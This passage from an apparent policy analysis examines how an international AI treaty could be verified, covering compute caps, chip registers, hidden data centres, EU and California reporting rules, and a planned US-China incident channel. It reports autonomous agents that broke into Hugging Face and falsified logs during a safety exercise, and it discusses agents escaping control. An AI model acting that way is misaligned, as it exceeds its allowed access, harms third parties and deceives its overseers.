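The paper cites a precedent for nearly every article. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships by tonnage, and the 1991 START I nuclear treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange the locations of their strategic arms. The compute cap follows the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, and the monitoring of chips follows the IAEA's use of cameras and seals. The paper acknowledges that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a measure and does not guarantee that it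 will work.

States would send their declarations to a new implementing body, the Coalition Technical Body, which would have to protect trade secrets but also pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The commentary cites the IAEA's confidentiality rules as a model, but the IAEA doesn't share one country's declarations with another. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model, for example, would have to show its code and data to the new body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, whose countries have firms that compete with it.

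Inspectors could also visit undeclared sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 such visits a year in any one country. The draft adapts these challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The draft instead requires the Council's consensus before an inspection can start, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. This seems a serious flaw in a treaty meant to reassure those two governments about each other, although the draft also relies on their intelligence services.

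The authors don't expect governments to accept all of this soon, and they outline a slower route. At an early stage, the two powers would confidentially tell each other once a year what their most important AI systems can do, what hardware runs them and where their data centres are. They would also announce major training runs in advance. Other countries could volunteer simple counts of their data centres and large models. Governments could do most of this without inspectors.

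### How inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that a state first report where its AI chips are. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Each data centre would keep a register of the jobs its chips had run. Inspectors would re-run a sample of these jobs, add up the chip-hours used by all the registered jobs, and check that the hours left unaccounted for were too few for a banned training run. This "compute accounting" is similar to the IAEA's accounting for uranium, but it measures chip-hours instead of kilograms.

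In July 2025 Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, drew on 18 expert interviews to divide the problem much as nuclear inspectors do. One task is to check that declared computing was what the state claims. The other is to check that there was no undeclared computing, either on spare chips in a known data centre or in a hidden one. They propose six layers of checks:

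- security features inside the chips;
- devices that tap the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for instance, a data centre's power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own. But engineers have yet to build or test much of the technology in the first three, and a determined state could probably get around those layers for now. The other three could start fairly soon, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The proposal would also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, which is roughly how the IAEA's Board dealt with North Korea in 1993.

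The six layers were designed for the use of thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months can do about 10^25 operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit. So even if all six layers worked as intended, a state could break that limit with a run smaller than the layers were designed for.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows most openly from nuclear treaties. It proposes an international agency to monitor how governments regulate their largest AI developers. A separate agreement would let only states with certified regulation import the most advanced chips, starting with a registry that gives each chip a unique number. Access to chips would give governments a reason to declare, which most of the weapons treaties lack. Belfield planned to build on national rules, including a US presidential order that made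 companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### What companies already have to report

Two laws already set thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

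| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the threshold | Publish a report by the time of release |
| Serious incident | Tell the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Immediate danger to life | No separate rule for these models | Tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours |
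| Use inside the company | No regular summary | Large developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |

Suppose a large Californian company decides on 1 February 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sell it in Europe. It already knows the model will pass the European threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February, which may be before training begins. It does not have to notify California of the training run.

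The company releases the model in September. On 1 October it discovers that hackers have copied the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that anyone would need to run it. If the company has signed the European code, it has five days to report the theft. In California, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If the thieves use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the company learns of this on 10 October, it has until 25 October to report the incident to California.

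California may forward such a report to the federal government, which could warn other countries. In this example the Commission would hear first but have less freedom to warn others, because it can share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have a confidentiality arrangement.

SB 53 covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but it leaves another gap by excluding tests designed to provoke such behaviour. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A company in OpenAI's position could argue that it had nothing to report.

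With these filings, the Commission could already tell other governments which very large models companies sell in Europe, and the United States could pass on incidents reported in California. Neither law requires companies to report how many chips they have or where they are, or to give notice of a training run just because it passes 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty's duty begins.

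### Counting chips and training runs

AI chips, like warheads and barrels of nerve agent, are easy to count once an inspector can see them. They are also expensive, and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas sensitive export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. In this respect, chips are better suited to declaration than most chemicals are.

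The danger depends on how chips are used, and the same chips that answer customers' questions can train a new model. Compute accounting is the best solution so far, but it has to be very precise. At the speed the draft treaty assumes, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could do about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, or 77 times the banned amount. The centre's register would have to account for nearly 99% of that capacity to rule out a single banned run. Chemical declarations fall far short of that precision, since the OPCW finds discrepancies in 70% of the larger transfers. Computer logs are better than chemical traders' records, but an operator can falsify them.

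Developers could also evade the draft's limit by splitting their chips among small sites. A hundred offices with 16 H100s each would individually stay within the limit, but together their chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. The draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover that the offices were connected. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for data centres.

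### Finding hidden data centres

An intelligence service would almost certainly find a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents because it is so large and uses so much electricity. Scher and colleagues think a service could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

The draft's figures imply that a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in about 12 days, and one with 100 could do it in four months. Even the sites that inspectors are least likely to find are therefore big enough to break the treaty at its present threshold. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the 1,000 chips would need more than three years, so hiding would be much harder. Negotiators would have to choose between a limit they could check fairly well and the lower one that the draft proposes as safe.

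Inspectors would also lack an equivalent to the samples that helped expose gaps in North Korea's and Syria's declarations, because a chip that has finished a training run looks like any other chip. The resulting model might reveal an undeclared run, but only if its owner let outsiders use it.

Sales records are the most promising substitute. If a country bought 200,000 AI chips and declared 180,000, someone would have to explain the difference. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, so the records should be fairly good for new chips. They will be worse for already smuggled chips, and China is building its own supply chain. Whistleblowers could also help, and the draft would offer them asylum, which no existing safeguards agreement does.

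A government might also leave sites out because it understandably feared they would be attacked. As a last resort, the draft would allow states to use cyberattacks or military force against AI hardware, even in a country that belonged to the treaty. The chip register would give the United States and China the location of every cluster they might one day want to destroy. The authors see this as an advantage, because chips in known locations are easier to disable, which might make states less tempted to cheat. Iran cited the threat of attack to justify its late notice of Fordow. A government with the same fear might well declare its large, visible data centres but not a few of its small ones.

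### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year. A compute threshold of *T* will still cover that ability after *t* years only if the parties lower it to *T*/*k*^*t*.

Scher and colleagues put *k* at 3, based on a 2024 estimate of past progress in training methods. The following figures result from applying that value to their ban.

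| Years from now | Threshold needed to catch the same ability | Time 16 H100s would take |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

The parties would also have to lower the limit on clusters to keep unmonitored chips two years away from the same ability. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after a year and to less than one after three years, at which point the treaty would be regulating powerful home computers.

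The Chemical Weapons Convention changes far more slowly than a compute threshold would need to. Adding Novichoks to its schedules took 27 months, during which the threshold would have had to fall about twelvefold. Five years later, most parties had still not reported updating their national law to reflect the change, and the threshold would have had to fall another 243-fold.

The comparison is a little unfair because the chemical treaty's general ban always covered Novichoks. The draft treaty also bans developing superintelligence "by any means". But companies couldn't tell from a general ban which training runs to report, so the declarations would still depend on an up-to-date numerical threshold.

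To solve this, the draft would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately when delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. At *k* = 3, the right threshold falls by less than a tenth in a month, so the procedure is easily fast enough. Its weakness is that either the United States or China could let an inconvenient change expire in the Council.

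*k* is also only an average, and progress can come in jumps. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years' progress. If *k* were 10, the threshold would have to fall about 180-fold in 27 months. The draft would therefore restrict research into better training methods to try to bring *k* down towards 1. That might work, but inspectors would have to monitor what researchers were working on, which is much harder than counting chips.

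Belfield expected thresholds to rise over time, so that only a few of the very largest models would face scrutiny. That suits a regulator that wants to hear about the most advanced models, because it can raise the threshold as companies build bigger ones. A threshold meant to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands has to fall instead.

### What governments know about their own companies

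Governments would depend on company reports here too, but Belfield thought that AI regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies instead of thousands of chemical plants. A handful of competent regulators might be enough for an agreement about the largest models, but the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would require them almost everywhere.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that the United States and China would each need rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents before the two countries could warn each other. The United States has only part of such a system, because SB 53's reports go to a state office that can forward them but doesn't have to. Even a regulator that receives a report may not be able to judge it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that endorsement by the two countries' leaders will produce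 "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds.

Governments may also know a great deal and choose not to declare it. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will be heavily involved in the largest future AI projects. A ministry that ran such a project would have complete information about it and strong reason to withhold it as a defence secret. Better company reporting would not solve this problem, so negotiators would need the inspections and intelligence that the verification studies describe.

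### Who should receive the declarations

A depositary, such as the UN Secretary-General, would be the cheapest recipient of declarations. The Secretary-General could circulate a list of each country's regulators, reporting thresholds and total number of AI chips without hiring engineers, but could not check the total and would be too slow for accident reports.

Declarations that must be checked need an implementing body. The Coalition Technical Body would have inspectors and could stop a training run, which would make it far more powerful than the OPCW. It would also hold records of where most of the world's AI chips are and have access to unreleased models, so it would be a major target for spies. A more modest agency could start with the chip register and leave code and data at the data centre, where inspectors could read them without taking copies. The draft already allows for this.

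Urgent warnings have to go directly from one government to another, as missile notifications do. A bilateral link is fast and lets each side decide how much to reveal, but other countries learn nothing from it unless someone tells them.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

The two governments have been discussing such a link for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side turned the conversation to export controls on chips. The idea came up again in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

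The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a system of notices for AI incidents that could threaten national security. After the US and Chinese presidents met in Washington days later, the White House announced that the countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese government confirmed it in nearly the same words, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the channel covers current AI systems as well as future ones.

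Little else about the channel is public. On 10 November, Bessent called it a direct channel for serious incidents but did not give a start date or explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's main news afterwards was about military decisions, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mentions AI safety risks and human control in general terms. Neither article indicates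 that the channel has opened.

The governments have not announced what counts as an incident, and the experts VOA interviewed gave different answers. Triolo suggested including any case in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in might meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. If the two governments leave the threshold vague, each can decide afterwards that an embarrassing incident fell below it, as a state can after a reactor accident.

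The record of missile notices suggests which alerts the United States and China would send. If an American company's agent escaped and began attacking Chinese hospitals, China might take it for a deliberate American attack, so the United States would have a strong reason to explain quickly. A government would have less reason to report an agent that escaped and did no visible damage, because the warning would reveal a company's weakness to its main rival and bring the government little benefit. Unless the two sides commit themselves to specific triggers, the channel will probably carry alerts about attacks but few about escapes that do no visible damage.

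It also has a weaker legal basis than the launch notices. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Either government could apparently stop answering without breaking a treaty. A short written agreement with fixed formats and regular test messages, like those of the nuclear risk reduction centres, would be a considerable improvement, and neither side would have to limit its AI.

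### Which declarations could be public

Existing laws already provide for publishing some of this information. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of incidents that does not identify the companies.

An international agreement could make public each country's total number of AI chips, its number of large data centres, and the approximate training compute of models already on sale. The largest data centres are hard to hide, so publishing their locations would reveal little. Serial numbers, the addresses of smaller sites and plans for future training runs should stay with the implementing body, because thieves, rivals and military planners could use them. Details of a new kind of cyberattack should stay secret at least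 until companies have fixed the flaw it exploits.

Even declared totals could be useful, because researchers could compare them with chipmakers' sales, electricity use and satellite images. If a country declared 300,000 chips but known sales came to 500,000, researchers could ask where the other 200,000 had gone, even if inspectors had not.
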